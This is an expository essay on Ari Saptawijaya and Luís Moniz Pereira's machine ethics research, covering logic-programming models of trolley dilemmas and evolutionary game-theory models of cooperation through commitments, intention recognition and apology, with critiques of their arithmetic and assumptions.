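# Ari Saptawijaya and Luís Moniz Pereira on joining the individual and collective sides of machine ethics

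## The two realms and the people who worked on them

Machine ethics is the study of how to give machines the ability to make moral decisions, and of what people can learn about morality from such models. An early program, Jeremy (2005), applied Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. For each person affected by a decision, it multiplied the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure by its duration and probability. It then added up the results and recommended the decision with the highest total. Other researchers trained neural networks on cases of killing and letting die, or looked for formal logics for expressing ethical codes.

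Luís Moniz Pereira is a Portuguese computer scientist, and Ari Saptawijaya is an Indonesian computer scientist who took his doctorate in Lisbon. In *Bridging Two Realms of Machine Ethics* (2015), they distinguish an individual realm from a collective one. The individual realm concerns how a single agent reasons about which actions are permissible and on what grounds, which they model with logic programming. The collective realm concerns how norms and cooperation arise in a population of agents, which they model with evolutionary game theory. They hold that the two realms can be joined, and that populations of agents able to reason would develop better morals than populations of simple ones.

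Vishwanath and Slavkovik, in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, distinguish the two fields by aim, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Machine ethicists try to embed ethical theories in AI, while alignment researchers develop techniques to make AI agents behave as humans intend. The individual realm fits their description of machine ethics well, since Pereira and Saptawijaya take principles from moral philosophy and write them into programs. The collective realm fits it less well, because researchers there set up a game and observe whether cooperation becomes established, without writing a moral theory into the agents.

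### Logic programming

A logic program consists of facts and if-then rules from which a computer draws conclusions. The programmer states what holds, and a general procedure built into the language works out what follows. Prolog is the best-known language of this kind. Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *The Potential of Logic Programming as a Computational Tool to Model Morality*, use rules like these for a runaway trolley that will hit five people unless someone throws a switch and sends it down a side track, where it will kill one:

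```
trolley_straight <- watching.
kill(1) <- throwing_switch.
end(save_men, ni_kill(N)) <- kill(N).
```

The arrow means "if", and the capital N is a variable that can stand for any number. Given the fact `throwing_switch`, the computer derives `kill(1)` from the second rule. That conclusion matches the condition of the third rule with N = 1, so the computer then derives `end(save_men, ni_kill(1))`, which means that the men are saved and one person is killed non-intentionally. It derives nothing about the trolley going straight on, because it was not given the fact `watching`.

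The computer can also apply the same rules backwards. Given the goal of saving the men, it looks for a rule whose conclusion matches the goal, takes that rule's condition as its new goal, and reaches `throwing_switch` in two steps. It may assume this action if the programmer has marked it as open to the agent and the assumption breaks no stated constraint. This search for assumptions or actions that would achieve a goal or explain an observation is called abduction, and most of the modelling in the individual realm depends on it.

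Rules can also contain conditions of the form "not p", which hold as long as the computer cannot derive p. This suits moral principles with exceptions, because a conclusion stands until someone adds a fact that triggers the exception. Much still depends on the person who writes the rules. In the example above, the computer treats the killing as unintended only because the programmer wrote that into the third rule.

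### Evolutionary game theory and the Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, though both would gain from mutual cooperation. In *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, Pereira, Han and Lopes (2021) explain the name with a story about two suspects who cannot communicate. If both stay silent, each gets six years in prison; if both confess, each gets eight. A suspect who confesses alone gets two years, and the other gets ten. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve eight years instead of six.

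Work on cooperation often reduces the story to a cost and a benefit. In the version that Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013), in *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, adopt to simplify their results, a cooperator pays a cost c so that the other player receives a larger benefit b. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. With c = 1 and b = 4, a player's payoffs are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
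|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 4 | 0 |

In either column the defector comes out ahead by exactly 1, the cost saved.

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how strategies spread in a population when the more successful ones are copied more often. Unlike classical game theory, which studies what a rational player would choose, it does not require players to be rational. Each player has a strategy, earns payoffs with it, and occasionally compares those payoffs with another player's. "Evolution" here can mean that successful players have more offspring or that others imitate them.

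Suppose that a share x of a large population cooperates and that players meet at random. A cooperator then earns 3x − (1 − x) = 4x − 1 on average, and a defector earns 4x. If 90% of players cooperate, cooperators average 2.6 and defectors 3.6; if 10% cooperate, the averages are −0.6 and 0.4. Defectors earn 1 more at every value of x, so copying reduces cooperation until no cooperators remain. The average payoff across the whole population is 3x, which falls from 3 to 0 as cooperation disappears, even though each player who switched did so to earn more.

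How fast this happens depends on how strongly payoffs influence the players. In the rule that Han and colleagues use, player A copies player B's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))), where f_A and f_B are their payoffs and β measures how much the difference counts. At β = 0, A copies B half the time. At β = 0.1, the value in their illustrations, a payoff gap of 1 makes a cooperator copy a defector with probability 0.525 and a defector copy a cooperator with probability 0.475. This bias is small, but it always favours defectors. In a population of 100 playing the game above at this β, a single defector among 99 cooperators eventually takes over about one time in ten, while a single cooperator among 99 defectors does so about three times in a million. Under random copying, each would have a one in a hundred chance.

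Cooperation therefore needs a supporting mechanism to survive. Biologists and economists had already identified several, including kinship, repeated encounters and networks of neighbours. Pereira and his co-authors on the collective side added cognitive abilities, such as recognising a partner's intentions or agreeing before the game on compensation for defection.

### Danielson's moral robots

Two decades earlier the Canadian philosopher Peter Danielson had combined logic programming and games. His *Artificial Morality* (1992) describes "moral robots", simulated players that do better than amoral competitors in a tournament of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken (in which mutual defection is the worst result for both sides). He wrote the players in Prolog.

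The legal philosopher Lothar Philipps explains the design in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (1994). The players meet only once, and each can recognise the other's strategy before moving. Danielson insisted on single encounters because a player who cooperates to keep a profitable partner is still only pursuing its own interest. Another philosopher, David Gauthier, had proposed as a moral strategy the conditional cooperator, which cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it. Danielson found this less than fully rational, because a player can defect at no risk against someone who always cooperates and, in the game above, earn 4 instead of 3. He therefore proposed a "reciprocal cooperator", which cooperates only with players whose cooperation depends on getting cooperation back.

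Gauthier replied that this was a moral monster. Danielson defended it on evolutionary grounds. Conditional cooperators help unconditional cooperators survive, and defectors then live by exploiting the unconditional cooperators. A society of reciprocal cooperators pushes out both unconditional cooperators and defectors. Philipps, who otherwise took the work seriously, thought this argument collapses once we picture real people instead of abstract players, because we would then have to recommend eliminating the careless to deprive profiteers of their income. The objection also has force beyond Danielson's book. A strategy can succeed in a population without being morally good, so anyone who studies morality through the spread of strategies has to explain how success relates to moral merit.

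Saptawijaya and Pereira cite Danielson as a predecessor whose purpose was "somewhat different" from that of most machine ethics. He aimed to show that moral agents can solve social problems that amoral agents cannot. Danielson's Prolog programs were themselves the players. Pereira and Saptawijaya instead bring together work on logic programs that model deliberation about dilemmas such as the trolley case and work on populations made up mostly of much simpler agents with a fixed set of actions.

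### From a workshop to a book

The proposal to join the realms goes back to a workshop on robots' ethical systems that the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence held in Vienna on 27 and 28 September 2013. The resulting position chapter, *The Potential of Logic Programming*, is almost entirely about the individual realm, with one short section on populations near the end. The last section, "Message in a Bottle", is three sentences long, and the third connects the two realms: "cognition affords improved emerged morals in populations of situated agents". "Situated" means placed in an environment in which the agents act.

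*Bridging Two Realms* appeared in 2015, while the Vienna chapter was still in press. Pereira and Saptawijaya now surveyed the collective realm at length alongside the individual one, and added a discussion of how human morality evolved. They also recast their message as a research question, asking whether findings about individual cognition in groups of interacting agents apply to evolving populations, and vice versa. They kept the closing statement of the bridge word for word, and it also appears in their short undated piece *Software with Ethical Discernment*.

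The fullest joint treatment is Pereira and Saptawijaya's *Programming Machine Ethics* (2016), a 175-page book with one part on each realm and a coda. The reviewer Sean Welsh described it as "mostly about programming normative rules into robots and machines", which describes the individual realm. Pereira has kept the division but sometimes uses other names for the realms. In the abstract of his 2021 APPIA talk, *From Machine Morals to the Machinery of Morality*, he calls them "the cognitive and the populational".

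### Who did what

Saptawijaya and Pereira did not contribute equally to both sides. Saptawijaya, born in Denpasar in 1976, took a master's degree in computational logic at Dresden before his doctorate in Lisbon. His thesis, *Machine ethics via logic programming* (2015), belongs wholly to the individual realm and does not deal with populations. By his own summary, its contributions are new techniques for abduction and for updating a program's rules, a method for evaluating counterfactuals (statements about what would have happened if something had been different), and applications of these to examples from the moral literature.

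Pereira produced the population results with The Anh Han, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts. When the 2015 chapter discusses introducing cognitive abilities into populations, it credits "one of us (Pereira and the mentioned co-authors)", and its acknowledgements thank Han, Santos and Lenaerts for the use of material from their joint publications. According to the author statement in *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, all four designed the research and wrote the paper, and Han implemented the models.

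Besides Pereira, only Han had worked on both sides, building reasoning agents and models of evolving populations. Pereira and Han developed a logic programming system called Evolution Prospection Agent, and in 2012 Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira used it for trolley cases in which the agent is unsure of the facts. Han is not an author of either the 2015 chapter or the 2016 book.

After his doctorate, Saptawijaya worked at Universitas Indonesia, and none of his later work described here addresses the bridge between the two realms. He wrote more with Pereira, on logic programming. Their *Logic Programming for Modeling Morality* and *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, a chapter for a German handbook of machine ethics, both match viewpoints from moral philosophy and psychology to features of logic programs. His 2020 papers, listed in the bibliography *Ari Saptawijaya*, concern abduction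 and actual causality, the question of which event caused a given outcome. A 2020–21 project in the records of Universitas Indonesia applied abduction to explaining machine learning models. In 2025 he co-wrote a survey of methods for detecting fake faces in face recognition and, according to the Indonesian journal index Garuda, a paper on using language models to extract logic rules from technical standards.

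Pereira continued to work on the population side. In their 2021 review, he and his colleagues mention the logic programming models briefly as prior work and focus mostly on games. By then, the abilities studied with games had grown to include guilt, revenge and forgiveness.

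## Moral reasoning inside a single agent

Philosophers have built many variants of the trolley case to work out why saving five people by an act that kills one seems acceptable in some cases and not in others. The version with the switch and the side track, described earlier, is called Bystander. In the Footbridge case, someone can stop the trolley only by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path. One person dies and five live in both cases, yet most people in experiments permit the switch and condemn the push. The doctrine of double effect accounts for the difference by allowing harm as a side effect of a greater good but not as the means to it. The man on the side track plays no part in the rescue, so his death is a side effect, but the man pushed off the bridge is used to stop the trolley.

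### Constraints first, then preferences

Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *Logic Programming Applied to Machine Ethics*, describe how they turn the doctrine into a program. The programmer lists the actions open to the agent, such as throwing the switch or merely watching. By abduction the computer generates each possible decision together with its consequences. It then applies an integrity constraint, a rule stating what must never hold:

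```
false <- intentional_killing.
```

The constraint rules out any decision from which the computer can derive an intentional killing. The programmer writes separate rules for each case to define what counts as an intentional killing. In Footbridge, the push counts as one, so only watching remains. In Bystander, both actions satisfy the constraint, so the agent compares their consequences using rules called preferences. One death is better than five, so it throws the switch.

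Because the agent applies the constraint before the preference, no number of lives can outweigh an intentional killing. The agent would leave the man on the bridge alone even if five hundred people stood on the track. Saptawijaya and Pereira call the constraint deontological, meaning that it forbids a kind of act whatever the results, and they call the preference utilitarian.

They also try to model the difference between quick and deliberate moral judgment, which psychologists attribute to two interacting mental processes. Their system QUALM stores the solutions that abduction finds, a technique known as tabling. When a similar goal recurs, the agent can reuse the stored decision without repeating the search, or reconsider it by checking the rules that supported it. This captures the speed of intuition better than its independence from deliberation, because a stored solution is the result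 of earlier deliberation, whereas in the psychologists' account the two processes can compete and produce different answers.

A stored decision can still clash with new circumstances. In Saptawijaya and Pereira's example, a robot must rescue a princess by defeating one of two guards, a giant spider or a human ninja. The program rates the robot's prospects of survival at 0.4 against the spider and 0.7 against the ninja. Under a rule that accepts only fights rated above 0.6, the robot decides to fight the ninja. Saptawijaya and Pereira call this rule utilitarian, although it considers only the robot's own survival. The princess then forbids the robot to kill a human. Its stored decision conflicts with the ban, and the survival rule excludes the spider, so the robot finds no way to save her. When she imposes a "knight" rule, which requires the robot to save her at any risk, it fights the spider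 and does not survive. Each rule has a name that works as a switch, so someone can add or override moral rules without rewriting the rest of the program.

### The counterfactual test

If intentional killing is defined case by case, the programmer has to decide in advance which deaths are means and which are side effects. Pereira and Saptawijaya later developed a more general test that uses counterfactuals. If the goal would not have been achieved without the harm, the harm was a necessary cause of the goal, and the doctrine of double effect forbids the action. Otherwise, the harm was only a side effect.

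They evaluate the statement by adapting a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, without its probabilities. First, the computer uses abduction to explain what happened, which fixes the background circumstances. Second, it imposes the change, overriding any rule that would have produced E and leaving everything else alone. Third, it checks whether G still follows.

In Bystander, the explanation is that someone diverted the trolley and a man was standing on the side track. If the trolley had not hit him, it would still have been on the side track, away from the five, and they would still have lived. The statement "if the man had not been hit, the five would not have been saved" is therefore false, so his death was a side effect and the doctrine of double effect permits throwing the switch.

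In the Loop case, the side track curves back towards the five, and a diverted trolley will reach them unless it hits a man heavy enough to stop it. The counterfactual "if the trolley had not hit the man, the five would have died" is true, so the doctrine of double effect forbids diverting the trolley.

Many philosophers nevertheless think that diverting the trolley in the Loop case is permissible. Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect allows this by distinguishing acting *in order that* a harm occurs from acting *because* it will occur. On Kamm's view, someone can divert the trolley because it will hit the man, without aiming to hit him.

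Pereira and Saptawijaya model this refinement with two more counterfactuals. The first, that the trolley would not have hit the man if he had not been on the side track, is true. The second, "if nobody had pushed the man, the trolley would not have hit him", is false in Loop, because he was on the track without being pushed. The agent needed no extra act to put him there, so the doctrine of triple effect permits the diversion.

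In the Loop-Push case, the looping track starts out empty, and the agent diverts the trolley and pushes a man onto the track to stop it. The second statement is true here because the trolley would have hit nobody without the push. The push causes the harm and the harm saves the five, so both doctrines forbid the plan.

| Case | Does hitting the man save the five? | Does the agent put him there? | Double effect | Triple effect |
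|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bystander** | No | No | Permitted | Permitted |
| **Loop** | Yes | No | Forbidden | Permitted |
| **Loop-Push** | Yes | Yes | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The test gives the verdicts that Pereira and Saptawijaya want, but it replaces a question about the agent's reasons with a question about the agent's deeds. Two people might throw the switch in Loop, one hoping to hit the man and the other merely accepting that the trolley will. Kamm's distinction separates them. The program treats them alike, since they do the same thing in the same circumstances. (In the population models "intention" has a simpler meaning, namely what a partner is about to do next.)

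Saptawijaya and Pereira count agreement with most experimental subjects as support for their models, but their papers report conflicting results for Loop. *Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira 2012) reports that subjects judge the diversion impermissible, citing the legal scholar John Mikhail. Three years later, Pereira and Saptawijaya write that experiments support permitting it, citing a study by Marc Hauser and colleagues, including Mikhail. The double-effect program fits the first report and the triple-effect program fits the second. Since one of the programs fits either result, agreement with the experiments on Loop is weak support for the models.

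The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects the assumption behind both doctrines, that intention settles whether an act is permissible. He thinks it usually only seems to do so because people confuse whether an action is permissible with whether the agent decided on it in the right way. On his account, an action is wrong when it breaks a general principle and no consideration justifies an exception. Saptawijaya and Pereira take this criticism seriously, and Scanlon's account suits their tools because logic programs handle rules with exceptions well. But their most developed examples depend on a doctrine whose appeal they, following Scanlon, describe as illusory.

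### Acting and judging under uncertainty

In all these cases the agent knows exactly what each action will cause. In 2012, Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira dropped that assumption by combining the Evolution Prospection Agent, which handles abduction and preferences, with P-log, a logic programming language for calculating probabilities.

In their revised Bystander case, the five people may help one another off the track. Each person gets help with probability 0.6. Anyone without help dies, and anyone with help still dies with probability 0.4, so each person dies with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, and all five die with probability 0.64⁵ = 0.107. The program multiplies this by five to get a loss of 0.54 lives from watching, compared with one life from throwing the switch, so the agent watches. If a helped person dies with probability 0.6 instead, the chance that all five die rises to 0.254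 and the loss to 1.27, so the agent throws the switch.

Han and colleagues present this as evidence that a moral decision should depend on the level of uncertainty. The principle is sound, but they mistakenly count only the outcome in which all five die and ignore those in which one to four die. If each of five people dies with probability 0.64, the expected number of deaths is 5 × 0.64 = 3.2, far more than one. Even if help always saved a person, the 40% chance of getting no help would give two expected deaths. An agent that counted all the deaths would always throw the switch, so the reversal would disappear.

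In Saptawijaya and Pereira's fuller treatment of the Footbridge case, Ian can push a man off the bridge in the hope that he lands near a switch, survives and turns the trolley away from five people onto an empty track. The man may instead die, or he may live and take revenge on Ian. The program gives each outcome a utility, including −5 for the death of the five and −10 for revenge, weights the utilities by probability and picks the action with the higher total. Suppose the five will certainly die if Ian does nothing, and the man, if pushed, will certainly land safely and save them. With a 0.2 chance of revenge, pushing scores −2 and doing nothing scores −5, so Ian pushes. With a 0.6 chance, pushing scores −6, so Ian lets the five die to avoid the risk of revenge.

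Han and colleagues list this among their "reasonable" results, explaining that "the decision maker's benefit and safety precede other factors". That priority follows from the −10, which makes revenge on Ian twice as bad as five deaths, and neither doctrine supports such a figure. The program for this case also has no constraint against intentional killing. Han and colleagues say that the push remains impermissible under double effect, though permissible under triple effect because Ian hopes the man will live, but the program only compares totals.

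The last example is about judging someone else's action. A man has died on the side track, and witnesses saw Ian on the bridge, but nobody saw a push. A jury must decide whether Ian pushed him intentionally. It would point to an accident if Ian was running in a hurry or the bridge was slippery. The programmer gives each of these a prior probability of 0.4 and sets the chance of an intentional push at 0.97 if neither holds, 0.55 if Ian was only running, 0.45 if the bridge was only slippery, and 0.05 if both hold. The program returns "guilty beyond reasonable doubt" if the probability exceeds 0.95 and "not guilty" if it is below 0.6.

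If the jury learns that Ian was running on a slippery bridge, the probability is 0.05 and the program acquits. If it learns only that the bridge was slippery, the probability is 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.29, and the program again acquits. If it learns that Ian was not running and the bridge was dry, the probability is 0.97 and the program convicts. If it learns only that the bridge was dry, the probability is 0.6 × 0.97 + 0.4 × 0.55, or about 0.80 (the paper prints 0.79). This is between the thresholds, so the program gives no verdict, which Han and colleagues interpret as a need for more evidence.

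Saptawijaya and Pereira connect this example to Scanlon's account because each new piece of evidence can serve as a reason for or against an exception. The example also shows how much the verdict depends on the chosen numbers. With no evidence on either point, the same inputs give a probability of 0.597, and the program acquits by a margin of 0.003. A real criminal court would have to acquit even at 0.80 if no more evidence arrived, because the prosecution would not have proved its case. Han and colleagues do say they are not trying to capture the full complexity of a court.

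### Objections and the authors' reply

In all these examples the programmer supplies the moral principle, the causal rules and any probabilities, and the computer works out what follows. Writing a doctrine as a program has some value because it forces the programmer to be exact and can reveal consequences the programmer did not foresee. But a correct verdict on a trolley case is weak evidence that a program can reason about morality, because the programmer knew the desired verdict and wrote the rules with it in mind. A better test would apply the same rules to a new case that someone else had described. The counterfactual method partly does this, since it uses one form of question for several cases, but a person still has to write out the causes and effects in each.

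The cases are also very small, usually with two actions to choose from. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, the philosopher Stenseke (2023) examines what happens as moral problems grow. Suppose an agent can combine any of n actions into a plan, and a plan's value can differ from the sum of its actions' values. To be sure of finding the best plan, the agent must evaluate all 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which is 15 for four actions and more than a billion for 30. If order matters, four actions allow 64 plans.

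Uncertainty adds another difficulty, because calculating probabilities in a network of causes and effects, even approximately, is in general NP-hard. This means that a fast method for it would also solve many other problems for which nobody has found one. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, while accepting that small problems and networks with a simple enough structure remain manageable. The trolley and jury programs are well within those limits, but an agent that had to plan in an open environment would face the difficulty.

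Constraints reduce the agent's work by removing options early, and stored decisions reduce it by avoiding repeated searches. Stenseke cites Pereira and Saptawijaya as an example of using moral rules as prior constraints, and objects that this gives deontology a much narrower role than it has in moral philosophy. He also warns more generally against relying on quick judgments. A rule that worked before may keep an agent from finding a better option through further thought. QUALM partly addresses this worry by letting the agent re-examine a stored decision, but the agent still needs a way to tell when to do so.

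Pereira and Saptawijaya have an answer to at least the first of these complaints, that the programmer chose the principles. They leave proposing new moral theories to philosophers and psychologists, and model known results taken "off-the-shelf". Han and colleagues likewise call their 2012 paper a proof of principle that a computer can model part of our understanding of ethical behaviour, and suggest using such programs to test ethical theories and to teach. This defence is fair, but it does not cover the causal rules and the numbers, which the researchers wrote themselves and which several of the verdicts depend on.

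The same difficulties affect logic-based machine ethics as a whole. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, find that logic is still widely used to build ethical theories into machines. Their survey includes the abduction work of Pereira, Saptawijaya and Han. They value such systems because a person can trace the reasoning behind each conclusion. But people still have to encode all the relevant information by hand, and few researchers have built complete systems for real situations. Vishwanath and Slavkovik report that more work in the field has used machine learning since about 2020. A system that learns from examples can respond to cases that nobody wrote rules for, but people have less control over what it learns.

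New logics still appear, including those in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) and *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026). Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) describes such logics as highly expressive but limited to classifying actions as permitted, forbidden or obligatory, and proposes instead measuring how far an action complies with each norm. Pereira and Saptawijaya's agents already allow some gradation, because their preferences can rank permitted actions by number, but their constraint against intentional killing is either met or violated.

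## How cooperation spreads in a population

Pereira, Han, Santos and Lenaerts studied three abilities that might sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma: intention recognition, commitment and apology. In each model they add a strategy that has the ability, along with strategies that exploit it. New strategies appear so rarely that the population usually settles on one before the next arrives, and they calculate what share of the time the population spends on each.

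### Intention recognition

An intention recogniser cooperates if it predicts that its partner will cooperate and defects otherwise, so a defector that it mistakes for a cooperator can exploit it.

In the first models, from 2011 and 2012, the same partners met repeatedly and the recogniser could learn from their past moves. Han and Pereira, in *Evolutionary Machine Ethics*, report that recognisers prevailed against two of the most successful known strategies for repeated games. One is tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's previous move. The other is win-stay-lose-shift, which keeps its move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Recognisers still prevailed when players sometimes made mistakes and when recognition reduced the recogniser's payoff. Strangers who meet only once have no past moves to learn from, so Pereira and his colleagues turned to agreements for those cases.

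### Commitment

A commitment is an agreement made before the game to cooperate, with compensation owed by whoever breaks it. In the 2013 model by Han and colleagues, a proposer pays a cost ε to arrange the agreement. If the partner accepts and then defects, the partner pays the proposer compensation δ. If the partner refuses, they do not play and both get nothing. The population contains five strategies:

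- **Proposers** offer a commitment and cooperate if the partner accepts.
- **Cooperators** always cooperate and accept any commitment, but never propose one.
- **Defectors** always defect and refuse commitments.
- **Fake committers** accept a commitment and then defect.
- **Free-riders** cooperate if someone else arranges a commitment and defect otherwise.

With b and c as the benefit and cost of cooperation, the player in each row earns:

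| | Proposer | Cooperator | Defector | Fake committer | Free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposer** | b − c − ε/2 | b − c − ε | 0 | δ − c − ε | b − c − ε |
| **Cooperator** | b − c | b − c | −c | −c | −c |
| **Defector** | 0 | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Fake committer** | b − δ | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Free-rider** | b − c | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two proposers need only one agreement, so each pays for it half the time.

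A strategy is risk-dominant over a rival if it earns more on average when each is played by half the population. This is the case when the sum of its payoffs against itself and against the rival is greater than the rival's total from the same two matchups. Against free-riders, a proposer's total is 2(b − c) − 3ε/2 and a free-rider's is b − c, so the proposer is risk-dominant if ε is below 2(b − c)/3. Against fake committers, the proposer's total is b − 2c + δ − 3ε/2 and the fake committer's is b − δ, so δ must exceed c + 3ε/4. Defectors are easier to beat because proposers decline to play with them, so ε need only be below 2(b − c).

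With b = 4 and c = 1, ε must therefore be below 2, and if ε = 0.4, δ must exceed 1.3. In the population of 100 described earlier, a single proposer with ε = 0.4 replaces all 99 defectors about one time in 25, compared with about three times in a million for a plain cooperator.

Proposers never beat plain cooperators, who enjoy the same cooperation without the burden of arranging agreements. The population therefore cycles. Cooperators replace proposers, one of the three defecting types replaces the cooperators, and proposers return. In the main example of Han and colleagues (b = 2, c = 1, ε = 0.25, δ = 4), the population still consists of proposers most of the time. Raising δ well above its threshold has almost no further effect. Han and Pereira conclude that contracts over small matters do not need extreme penalties, which might only discourage people from signing.

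The cost of arranging the agreement matters more. Above the limit on ε, free-riders take over, followed by defectors. Han and colleagues therefore tested proposers who refuse to play unless the partner pays half, so that free-riders can't play without sharing the cost. The limit on ε rises to 2(b − c), which is 6 instead of 2 in the example, and the threshold for δ falls to c + ε/4, which is 1.1 instead of 1.3. Near the new limit, though, each partner pays almost 3 to gain 3, so cooperation can spread while leaving everyone hardly better off.

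All these results assume that the population settles on a single strategy. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2017) dropped that assumption in *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* and found that proposers and free-riders can coexist. By their formula, proposers would make up about 93% of such a mixture in the example with ε = 0.4. The free-riders do little harm because they defect only when they meet each other.

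Free-riders even help cooperation if the proposer must give up ε before learning whether the partner will accept. A lone proposer among defectors then loses ε in every encounter. Free-riders do no worse than defectors as long as nobody proposes, so they can become common by chance, and proposers then have partners to cooperate with. When Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues removed the free-riders from this version, defectors took over. In repeated games, free-riders usually reduced cooperation.

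### Comparison with punishment

Costly punishment involves no prior agreement. A player who meets a defector gives up ε of their own payoff afterwards to reduce the defector's by δ. Han and colleagues found that the punishment has to be much larger than the compensation used in commitments to produce as much cooperation. With ε at about 0.05, δ had to be about 14 to match commitments, in a game where the benefit of cooperation was only 2. One reason is that when there is nobody to punish, punishers earn no more than cooperators who don't punish. These cooperators can then spread by chance, and defectors exploit them.

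Punishment does better when both ε and δ are large. By the same half-and-half comparison, punishers beat defectors if δ exceeds 2c + ε, so harsher punishment can make up for a higher cost. Higher compensation cannot make up for a higher cost when proposers bear all of it, because free-riders keep their agreements and never owe compensation. Sharing the cost largely removes this weakness.

Punishment also has the problem that defectors can use it against cooperators. Commitments avoid this because only players who accepted an agreement can owe compensation. In later work that Han and Pereira summarise, a population had both options. Commitments held back the defectors who punished cooperators, and players who punished only defectors then took over because they did not have to pay for agreements. Cooperation was higher than with either option alone.

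### If the compensation is not paid

The main objection to the commitment model is that it assumes someone will collect the compensation. A player who has broken an agreement has no reason to hand over δ voluntarily. Han and colleagues reply that if the proposer collects it with probability p, the average compensation is pδ, and proposers remain viable as long as pδ exceeds the threshold. In the example with ε = 0.4, δ must exceed 2.6 if proposers collect half the time and 13 if they collect one time in ten. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't settle who enforces the agreement or who pays for enforcement. If nobody can enforce it, p is zero and no value of δ is enough.

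Krellner and Han (2025), in *Words are not Wind*, accept that compensation may need a powerful authority, and use reputation instead of compensation. Two players who trust each other publicly agree to cooperate, and each gives up some payoff to make the agreement. Everyone else observes what they do. Players gain a good reputation by keeping the agreement and a bad one by breaking it, while behaviour outside agreements does not affect reputation. The most successful strategy makes agreements only with partners who have a good reputation, and cooperates only after an agreement.

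In simulations with 100 players and c = 1, cooperation exceeded 70% in almost all cases where b − 1 was greater than the cost of the agreement. It declined somewhat when b was very large. Trusting players who would commit with anyone then became common, and fake committers exploited them.

The model shows that a promise can support cooperation without a court, but it requires a lot of shared information. Everybody must know for certain which pairs made an agreement and watch every game, with only occasional errors about who cooperated. These conditions fit a village or an online marketplace with public ratings better than a private deal between strangers.

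### When reading intentions saves the cost

People often skip a contract with partners they feel sure of. In *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas*, Han, Santos and colleagues (2015) built a strategy that does the same. It predicts the partner's move and assigns the prediction a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence is above a threshold θ, the strategy acts on the prediction. Otherwise, it proposes a commitment.

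In one example, they set θ = 0.28 and assume that confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and matches accuracy. The player then relies on its prediction in 72% of encounters and is right in 64% of those.

An intermediate threshold θ works best. The player pays for unnecessary agreements if θ is too high, and defectors and free-riders exploit its mistakes if θ is too low. Recognition increases cooperation most when commitments are weak, either because they are expensive to arrange or because the compensation is small. The best threshold falls as agreements become more expensive and predictions more accurate, so the player does better to risk trusting others without an agreement more often. If predictions are too inaccurate, free-riders take over.

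In the 2015 model, accuracy is fixed and no strategy can get better at hiding its intentions. Real cheats would have an incentive to learn to look trustworthy, and doing so would lower the accuracy that the recogniser depends on.

### Apology

In a long relationship even a well-meaning player sometimes defects by mistake. Two tit-for-tat players then retaliate against each other in turn. *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) defines an apology as a payment γ to the injured partner, made before the next round. If a player defects and does not apologise, the relationship ends.

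Players using their main strategy propose a commitment at the start, cooperate, and apologise for their mistakes. A partner who accepts the commitment and then ends the relationship by defecting without an apology owes compensation δ. Two types of cheat try to exploit these players. Fake apologisers accept apologies but never make them. Fake committers defect in every round and apologise each time, hoping that the apology costs less than they gain.

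In the main example, a game lasts ten rounds on average and players make the wrong move 5% of the time, with b = 2, c = 1, ε = 1, δ = 2.5 and γ = 2. The population consisted of apologisers with commitments 75% of the time. When the researchers removed the commitment, and with it the compensation, apologisers' share of the time fell to 23%, while fake apologisers had 48%. By their calculation, apology alone can beat fake apologisers only if b is more than six times c, and tit-for-tat already does well in such easy games.

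The gap between 75% and 23% depends on a questionable step in the arithmetic. A fake apologiser gains b once, then the relationship ends and neither player earns more. Han and colleagues spread the cost of the commitment over all ten rounds, but divide the fake apologiser's single gain by only about 1.8. The fake apologiser therefore averages 1.05 per round against an apologiser, more than the 0.95 that two apologisers each earn when paired. Dividing by ten would lower the fake apologiser's average to about 0.2. Apologisers would then beat fake apologisers even without a commitment, because losing a good partner is already a heavy penalty. The claim that apology alone does little is therefore weaker than it appears from the percentages.

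The result that apologies must be costly does not depend on that step. Each time a fake committer defects, the partner loses c and receives γ. Apologisers with commitments are risk-dominant only if γ exceeds c by a small margin that covers part of the arrangement cost. In the example, the threshold is 1.08. The researchers call an apology above the threshold "sincere", though in the model this means only that γ is large enough. The most successful apologies were also costlier after a commitment than without one.

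Apologisers with commitments also outperformed win-stay-lose-shift, tit-for-tat and a more forgiving version of tit-for-tat at every error rate tested, up to 20%. Defectors prevailed when the population had no apologisers with commitments.

### Revenge and forgiveness

In *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015) let players continue the game after an agreement broke down. Without apologies, the most successful strategy proposed a commitment, cooperated while it lasted, and defected in every round after it was broken. This revenge raised overall cooperation because it made players lose more by breaking an agreement.

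Adding apology and forgiveness raised cooperation further if γ was high enough. With c = 1 and δ = 4, forgiving players did best when γ was between 1 and 4. When γ was below 1, players who defected and apologised in every round took over, and cooperation fell below its level with revenge alone. With a 10% error rate, revenge again became the better strategy when γ was above about 7.

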